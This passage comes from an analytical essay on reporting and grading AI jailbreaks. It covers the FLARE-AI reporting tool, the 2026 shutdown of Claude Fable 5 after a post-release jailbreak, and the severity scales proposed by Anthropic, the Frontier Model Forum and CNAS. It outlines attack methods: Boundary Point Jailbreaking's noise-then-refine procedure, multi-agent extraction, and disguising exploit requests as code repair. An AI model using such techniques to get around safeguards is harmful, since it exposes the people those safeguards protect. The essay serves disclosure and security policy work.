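This works for jailbreaks with some changes. When a company fixes ordinary software, users learn from the public notice that they need to install the update. The developer of a hosted chatbot can install the fix itself, so users need a notice less. Other developers with the same weakness and businesses that have built products on the model need the information more. It is also harder to confirm that a jailbreak has been fixed, because a small change of wording may make the attack work again. 0DIN therefore publishes a flaw in a model only when it judges that mainstream models are no longer materially affected. It sets no deadline for publishing these flaws, but application developers that respond to 0DIN get at most 120 days.

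In March 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called for shared reporting systems and better protection for researchers, including the safe harbours that some companies now offer. The proposal led to FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool released on 1 July 2026. Its developers first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

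Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one shared flaw to a dozen organisations could take the finder a day or more. They think many jailbreaks end up on social media partly because the right reporting channel is hard to find.

FLARE-AI replaces the separate forms with one. The finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual imagery of children. If it involves such imagery, the tool directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even submitting the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the finder fills in six to 30 fields, and the tool produces a report in a standard format that other software can read. The tool suggests recipients, including the developers of affected models, and the finder chooses which of them receive the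 report.

Reports to CERT/CC go into the system it already uses for software flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that specialists review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a standard identification number, so everyone knows they are discussing the same problem.

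It is too early to say whether FLARE-AI will get more jailbreaks repaired. At launch, it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers had tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and their comments improved the form. But Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether FLARE-AI affected the number of reports or the speed of repairs. Developers can also ignore reports sent through FLARE-AI, just as they can ignore emailed ones.

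Companies may not share the reports they receive, either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to an information-sharing agreement arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much the members use it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026) describes another industry group's proposed system for sharing AI security findings. Unless the systems exchange reports, finders may again have to choose between them.

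Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further, with a permanent clearinghouse that receives jailbreaks, grades them by a common standard, alerts every affected developer and pays the finder. This would address all three of their complaints, but a single theft could expose unrepaired jailbreaks for many models. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by not storing reports centrally, but a clearinghouse would need to keep them while it checked the findings and waited for repairs. The developers would also fund the bounties, so the clearinghouse would need a guarantee that a company could not withdraw its money after an unwelcome grade.

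## What happens when a model that passed its tests is jailbroken after release?

Reporting a jailbreak is much simpler when everyone agrees how serious it is. In June 2026, US government officials learned of a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release, and they took it far more seriously than Anthropic did. The dispute led Anthropic to switch the model off for every user for nearly three weeks. Much of the dispute was about what an attacker could already have done with other tools. The severity scales that Anthropic and an industry body have since proposed depend heavily on the same question.

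### Before the release

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It offered Fable 5 to the public, but offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from having the same abilities. In the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of people working on those safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

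Before release, outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak. But according to CNAS, Anthropic reported in the documentation it published with Fable 5 that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. The institute then took days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model acts on its own.

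CNAS doesn't say how many kinds of request this technique unlocked, so it may not have been a universal jailbreak like the one the institute found in GPT-5.5, which CNAS mentions just before it. Anthropic maintained on 30 June that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Both accounts can be true if the institute's technique unlocked too few kinds of request to meet Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic released the model knowing that skilled testers had made some progress against it, and said at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

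CNAS links the institute's recent speed to Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method the institute developed in February 2026. The method gives an outsider a rough substitute for the live classifier scores that Anthropic showed to some authorised testers. It adds random distortion to a large batch of harmful prompts until some get through, and uses the share that gets through as a score. Software then revises the attack to keep the score high while gradually removing the distortion. The finished attack works on undistorted prompts, often including some outside the original batch.

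### Two claims in three days

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after its launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny described using several AI agents together to extract useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots and what was supposedly the model's system prompt.

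Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic said Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models and does not switch off the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained general information that was already public. It reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce dangerous material.

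Much of this is convincing. Fable 5 passes restricted requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Pliny could easily have mistaken that model's answer for Fable 5's. Obtaining the system prompt also meant little, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts. But the company's definition of a jailbreak was unusually narrow. Refusal training is one of the safeguards, and someone who gets past it has jailbroken the model, even if the result is useless to a criminal. Three weeks later Anthropic itself used the word more broadly, writing that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were "minor", which describes Pliny's screenshots better than a flat denial does.

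The other claim came from researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, they presented a security test as a request to repair code. This form of disguised wording is very difficult to block because programmers routinely make honest requests of the same kind. CNAS adds that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model.

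If Anthropic had agreed to let the Amazon researchers attack the model, their work was an authorised test done after release. Otherwise it was a public jailbreak, although the public didn't know about it at first. Either way, it had a far greater effect than Pliny's public screenshots.

### The shutdown

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. CNAS reports that the Commerce Department issued the order after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to Fable 5. It was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that the order also applied to Anthropic employees who were not US citizens. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it suspended both models for everyone.

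Export controls were poorly suited to the problem. An American criminal could have used the technique as easily as a foreign one, yet the order barred only foreigners. It also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to organisations that Anthropic trusted. Those organisations lost a tool for finding and repairing flaws in their own systems. The government may have had no faster way to act, since no law gave it a general power to suspend a model.

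The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 first, on 26 June, for a set of American organisations. *Fable's return and fallout* quotes a letter to the company in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the negotiations had produced "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards for assessing the security of AI models. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

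### The repair

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the model's answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Someone who keeps trying could still get through. The figure covers only the technique in the report, and a new disguise would probably get through more often, as altered attacks did in Peng and colleagues' tests.

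Blocked requests still go to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration code. Blocking them therefore does very little to keep Amazon's particular findings from attackers. It makes sense only if the purpose was to stop people from using the technique to reach abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier blocks, so outsiders can't weigh that increase against the 99% figure. The company says it will refine the classifier to reduce these false positives.

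CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested both the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The wording is Anthropic's, and a statement from CAISI itself would be better evidence. If this account is accurate, it is awkward for the Commerce Department, because its own experts thought highly of safeguards that the department had considered too weak to leave in use.

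### How serious was the technique?

Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of the single exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models. Anyone can download Kimi K2.7, so no government order could have kept attackers from doing the same. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, which the safeguards blocked as a precaution, and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

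In statements quoted by CNAS, the company had also complained that it had received only "verbal evidence" of what it called "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The administration replied that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". That was a good reason to believe that the technique worked, but it did not show that the flaw was serious. The administration did not say in its description what an attacker would have gained.

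A better argument for the government is that Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5, which officials had reason to fear. Techzine quotes a claim that the National Security Agency had used Mythos to break into classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". If a simple change of wording could get Fable 5 to find ordinary flaws, it might also get the model to find rare ones in more difficult software. Anthropic describes reviewing the evidence with officials over the two weeks after 12 June, so they may not have had the company's comparison on that date. If all they had was a credible report about a very capable model, a short suspension was defensible even if the flaw later proved minor, but a suspension of 19 days is harder to defend.

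Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, but not how many tries or how much help they needed. A model that finds a flaw on its first try is more useful than one that finds it on its fiftieth, particularly to someone searching thousands of programs. The comparison also covers only the flaws that Amazon's researchers happened to look for, not everything the same wording might have unlocked. Anthropic could have addressed this by trying the technique on software with flaws that only Mythos 5 could find. If it did, it has not published the results.

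The demonstration code is awkward for Anthropic too. In July, Anthropic published a list of the cyber tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should allow or block, in four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant, offer far more to attackers than to defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing and developing exploits, are part of ordinary security work but imitate an attack. Fable 5 should block these as well.
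- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, mostly help defenders. Fable 5 allows many of these and blocks a large fraction as a precaution.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing security updates, should get through, apart from false positives.

Anthropic's list treats finding a vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it, and low-risk otherwise. On Anthropic's evidence, finding the flaws in Amazon's report was low-risk. But the list treats developing exploits as high-risk even when weaker models could write them. A short demonstration is less dangerous than an exploit ready for use in an attack, and Anthropic may not have meant to include demonstrations. Even so, Anthropic is too generous in describing the whole incident as routine defensive work.

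Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was "minor" at most, while admitting that it knew very little about the details. That is probably the best reading of the published evidence. Amazon's researchers had not shown that an attacker gained anything new, though Anthropic had not quite ruled out the possibility.

### Anthropic's severity scale

The company and the government had no common scale on which to settle the matter. In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of one, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had developed with its Glasswing partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 ("Informational") through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4 ("Critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

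- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score is 4, for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
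- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. It gets full marks if it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be. It scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve expertise, but capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak that produces work impressive to a professional hacker, but needs a very experienced jailbreaker to operate it, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers capability gain, because an attacker who has to separate good answers from bad still supplies much of the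 expertise.

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, unless the capability gain is zero. In that case the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives as an example of CJS-4 a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, and as an example of CJS-0 a jailbreak that produces a simple database attack found in common tutorials.

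An assessor may raise the provisional level but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous result (such as an unknown flaw in widely used software), a weakness that will take a long time to repair, and a jailbreak that becomes worse in combination with others. Anthropic's draft doesn't make clear whether an assessor may also raise the level of a jailbreak whose scoring stopped at zero. It should allow this, because two techniques that are useless separately might together get an attacker past both the classifier and the model's own refusals.

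Anthropic illustrates how capability gain depends on the date with Log4Shell, a flaw in very common logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious, because the attacker would have gained a way into a huge number of computers. If someone jailbreaks a model to do the same today, the capability gain is zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

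### One technique, two scores

Anthropic had not published its scale when the government acted, and neither side has published a score for Amazon's technique. But the scale's rules are clear enough to apply to each side's assumptions. The left-hand column below is based on Anthropic's view that weaker public models could do the same work. The right-hand column is based on the possibility, which officials may have feared, that the technique gave access to abilities close to those of Mythos 5.

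| | Weaker models could do the same | The technique reached Mythos-level abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, so the scoring stops | 3 or 4 |
| Breadth | Not scored | Above 0, because it worked on several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Probably high, because it took only a simple rewording |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 0 or full marks, depending on which rule applies |
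| Result | CJS-0 | Well above CJS-0, and possibly near the top |

Nothing about the prompt or Fable 5's answers changes between the columns. The only difference in the assumptions is what other models can do.

The stopping rule makes this choice more important than any other part of the scale. If the scores for breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability add up to 5, a capability gain of 1 gives a total of 6, but a capability gain of 0 gives no total. Two careful assessors who disagree slightly about whether a weaker model's answer was as good as Fable 5's could therefore end up with very different ratings.

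Another problem with discoverability is that its scoring rules can conflict. On 12 June Amazon's technique was confidential and came from a source the government trusted, so it should have scored 0. But it was also a simple rewording that many people might have tried, so it should have received full marks because it "might as well be public". Anthropic's draft does not specify which rule takes priority. By the time Fable 5 returned, the press had described the technique, so full marks clearly applied. The rating of a jailbreak with some capability gain could therefore rise within weeks because a journalist wrote about it.

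### Which alternatives should count?

Capability gain is worth measuring. If an attacker can get the same result from a free program, a jailbreak of an expensive model does no extra harm, and a government that shuts the model down protects nobody. Without such a comparison, any answer the developer meant to block could count as an emergency. But setting the baseline involves several choices that can change the result.

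One question is whether the baseline should count other models as they normally behave or as they behave after a jailbreak. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to jailbreak. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) concludes that an attacker whom one model refuses can move on to another. From the attacker's point of view, the baseline should therefore include everything a jailbroken Grok can do, and a jailbreak of Fable 5 would be serious only if it allowed something more.

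A rating based on capability gain measures the harm that one jailbreak adds, so it misses harm that several weak models cause together. Suppose three models can all write the same dangerous program after a jailbreak. Each jailbreak scores zero because the other two models offer the same help. If every developer uses this rating, none has a reason to hurry, and none could solve the problem alone. But if all three repaired their models, attackers would lose the ability altogether. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes a similar point, that the safety of the whole field depends greatly on its weakest models.

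Assessors also have to decide whose abilities count. Anthropic's scale gives its highest scores to jailbreaks that help experts and not only novices. That is reasonable for the most advanced attacks, which few people can carry out. But a jailbreak that lets 10,000 unskilled people each commit a fairly simple crime could do more damage than one that saves an expert a week of work. The scores for breadth and ease of weaponization account for this only if the capability gain is above zero. An assessor who considered only what experts could already do would put the gain at zero and stop before reaching those scores.

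Finally, the baseline rises as weaker models improve, so old jailbreaks get lower ratings even if nobody fixes them. The lower ratings correctly reflect what an attacker gains, but they would give a false picture of how well a developer was maintaining its safeguards. A company's serious jailbreaks could become minor ones just because its competitors caught up. Anyone who publishes a rating should therefore give its date and name the models in the comparison.

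### The Forum's framework and the CNAS proposal

Later in 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* compares it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual way of rating ordinary software flaws. Kumari says the framework aims to provide a common method for measuring attempts to get past models' cybersecurity safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

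It also has four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope describe severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery describe likelihood. According to Tom's Hardware, a capability gain of 3 means the jailbroken model can carry out attacks about as well as it could with no safeguards. A scope of 3 means the technique works without redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of cyber activity, such as finding flaws and writing malicious software. Ease of deployment is 0 if an expert must keep steering the model and 3 if a novice can start an automated attack with little effort. Ease of discovery is 0 if finding the technique takes a lot of money, privileged access or special equipment, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

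The Forum also treats capability gain as the most important score and uses it to limit the effect of the others. A jailbreak scores 0 if it offers nothing beyond existing tools, including those on the black market and models with weaker safeguards. Tom's Hardware gives the example of flooding a website with traffic until it fails, a service that criminals can already buy. A jailbreak that helped with this would score 0 unless it produced a better attack than the ones on sale. The Forum adds that a jailbreak that scores 0 can still be harmful, and that the developer should handle it through its normal policies and ordinary security ratings. This is better than calling the finding "Informational", because the jailbreak still gets a response.

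The Forum's capability scale seems to define a score of 0 by comparison with other tools, but a score of 3 by comparison with what the same model could do without safeguards. This may cause little trouble for a model as capable as Fable 5. But a complete jailbreak of a weak model could fit both scores, since the attacker would get everything the model could do and still gain nothing over existing tools. Presumably the 0 takes priority, because the whole framework depends on it.

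Assessors would disagree about Amazon's technique here, as they do on Anthropic's scale. They would give it 0 for capability gain if they accepted the comparison with weaker models, and up to 3 if they thought it gave the user most of what Mythos 5 could do. Either way, its scope would probably be low, because finding flaws and demonstrating one of them are closely related.

CNAS made its proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. It suggested four axes but no points:

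| Question | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does an attacker gain? | Capability gain, 0 to 4 | Capability gain, 0 to 3 | Unlocks |
| How widely does it work? | Breadth | Capability scope, 0 to 3 | Universality |
| How easy is it to use? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment, 0 to 3 | No separate axis |
| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery, 0 to 3 | Diffusion |
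| Does it work in long tasks? | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical | None |

CNAS usefully adds depth, which distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one exchange from one that lasts through a conversation and one that survives a long task in which the model acts on its own. Deeper jailbreaks are harder to achieve. The UK institute needed hours to jailbreak Fable 5 for a single exchange and days for longer tasks. Depth also matters to an attacker, because breaking into a network takes many steps. An assessor could count some of this under breadth or ease of weaponization, but a separate axis would make it harder to overlook.

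CNAS also treats capability gain differently. Its "unlocks" axis runs from mild or already available abilities to severe ones that attackers could not otherwise get. This still involves a comparison with existing tools, but a low result does not end the assessment. A jailbreak that unlocked nothing new could still attract attention if it was universal and widely available. However, CNAS doesn't explain how to combine the four axes, so two agencies could use the same proposal and reach opposite conclusions.

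The three proposals also differ in who would do the work. Anthropic plans to use its severity scale to decide how quickly it responds, and promises to begin deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. The Forum wants a standard that works across companies. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce the attack and its variants, and try it on other developers' models before grading it. Government testing would answer the strongest objection to Anthropic's comparison, which is that the company was assessing its own model during a dispute over whether people could use it.

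The government would then choose its response based on the grade. CNAS lists several options, from fixing the one jailbreak to restructuring the safeguards, limiting access to people with verified identities, and closing public access altogether. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would be useful whichever model the attackers chose. But CNAS would leave it to the agencies to authorise public disclosure, and an intelligence agency may prefer to keep a useful jailbreak secret, so researchers would need some guarantee that they could eventually publish.

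### Why testing had not settled the matter

The bounty testers had looked for a universal jailbreak, whereas Amazon's researchers found a narrow one. The bounty result is therefore weak evidence of how many narrow jailbreaks existed, and Anthropic had expected some. FAR.AI's July test has the same limitation. It also counted only universal jailbreaks, so its results could have omitted Amazon's technique.

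The technique was also hard to anticipate because the request looked innocent. Most red teams start with a plainly forbidden request and look for wording that gets it past the safeguards. To find this weakness, testers would have had to start with ordinary programming tasks and check whether the answers went further than the developer intended. They would have needed a precise list of what Fable 5 should and shouldn't do with vulnerable code. Anthropic published such a list in July, after the shutdown, but it would have been more useful to outsiders before the launch.

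Anthropic could also have compared its model with weaker ones during testing. When testers find a narrow jailbreak, they can give the same task to several public models and record which of them succeed, how often and at what cost. This takes more work than marking an answer as harmful or harmless. But if CAISI and the developer had agreed on the comparison models before the launch, they could have compared the jailbreak in Amazon's report with those models' results within a day or two. They might still have disagreed about what the technique could do elsewhere, but they would not have had to start the comparison from nothing after the model was in public use.

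Outsiders found the weakness quickly but were less able to establish how much it mattered, because that required access to Mythos 5, other companies' models and Anthropic's records of misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies dispute the severity of reports even from FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, and set their own timetables for repairs. Amazon's report got a fast response mainly because it reached officials who could force one. Few independent researchers can reach such officials, and it would be unwise to design a system that depends on their doing so.

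The shutdown may also have changed how other companies release models. Techzine reported that OpenAI, apparently alarmed by Fable 5's treatment, was holding back its GPT-5.6 models for a gradual release. A slower launch gives a small group of users time to find narrow jailbreaks before everyone has access. The shutdown could also make developers more reluctant to encourage outside testing, if they fear that one report will get their product shut down.

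Anthropic has since promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with company staff working alongside the testers. It has also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to share each new safeguard for them to test independently. These promises go further than the capability benchmark required by the June executive order. That benchmark would not have prevented the argument, because nobody disputed Fable 5's abilities. But the promises are voluntary and apply only to Anthropic. The company has called for strong regulation that would apply the same rules to every frontier developer.
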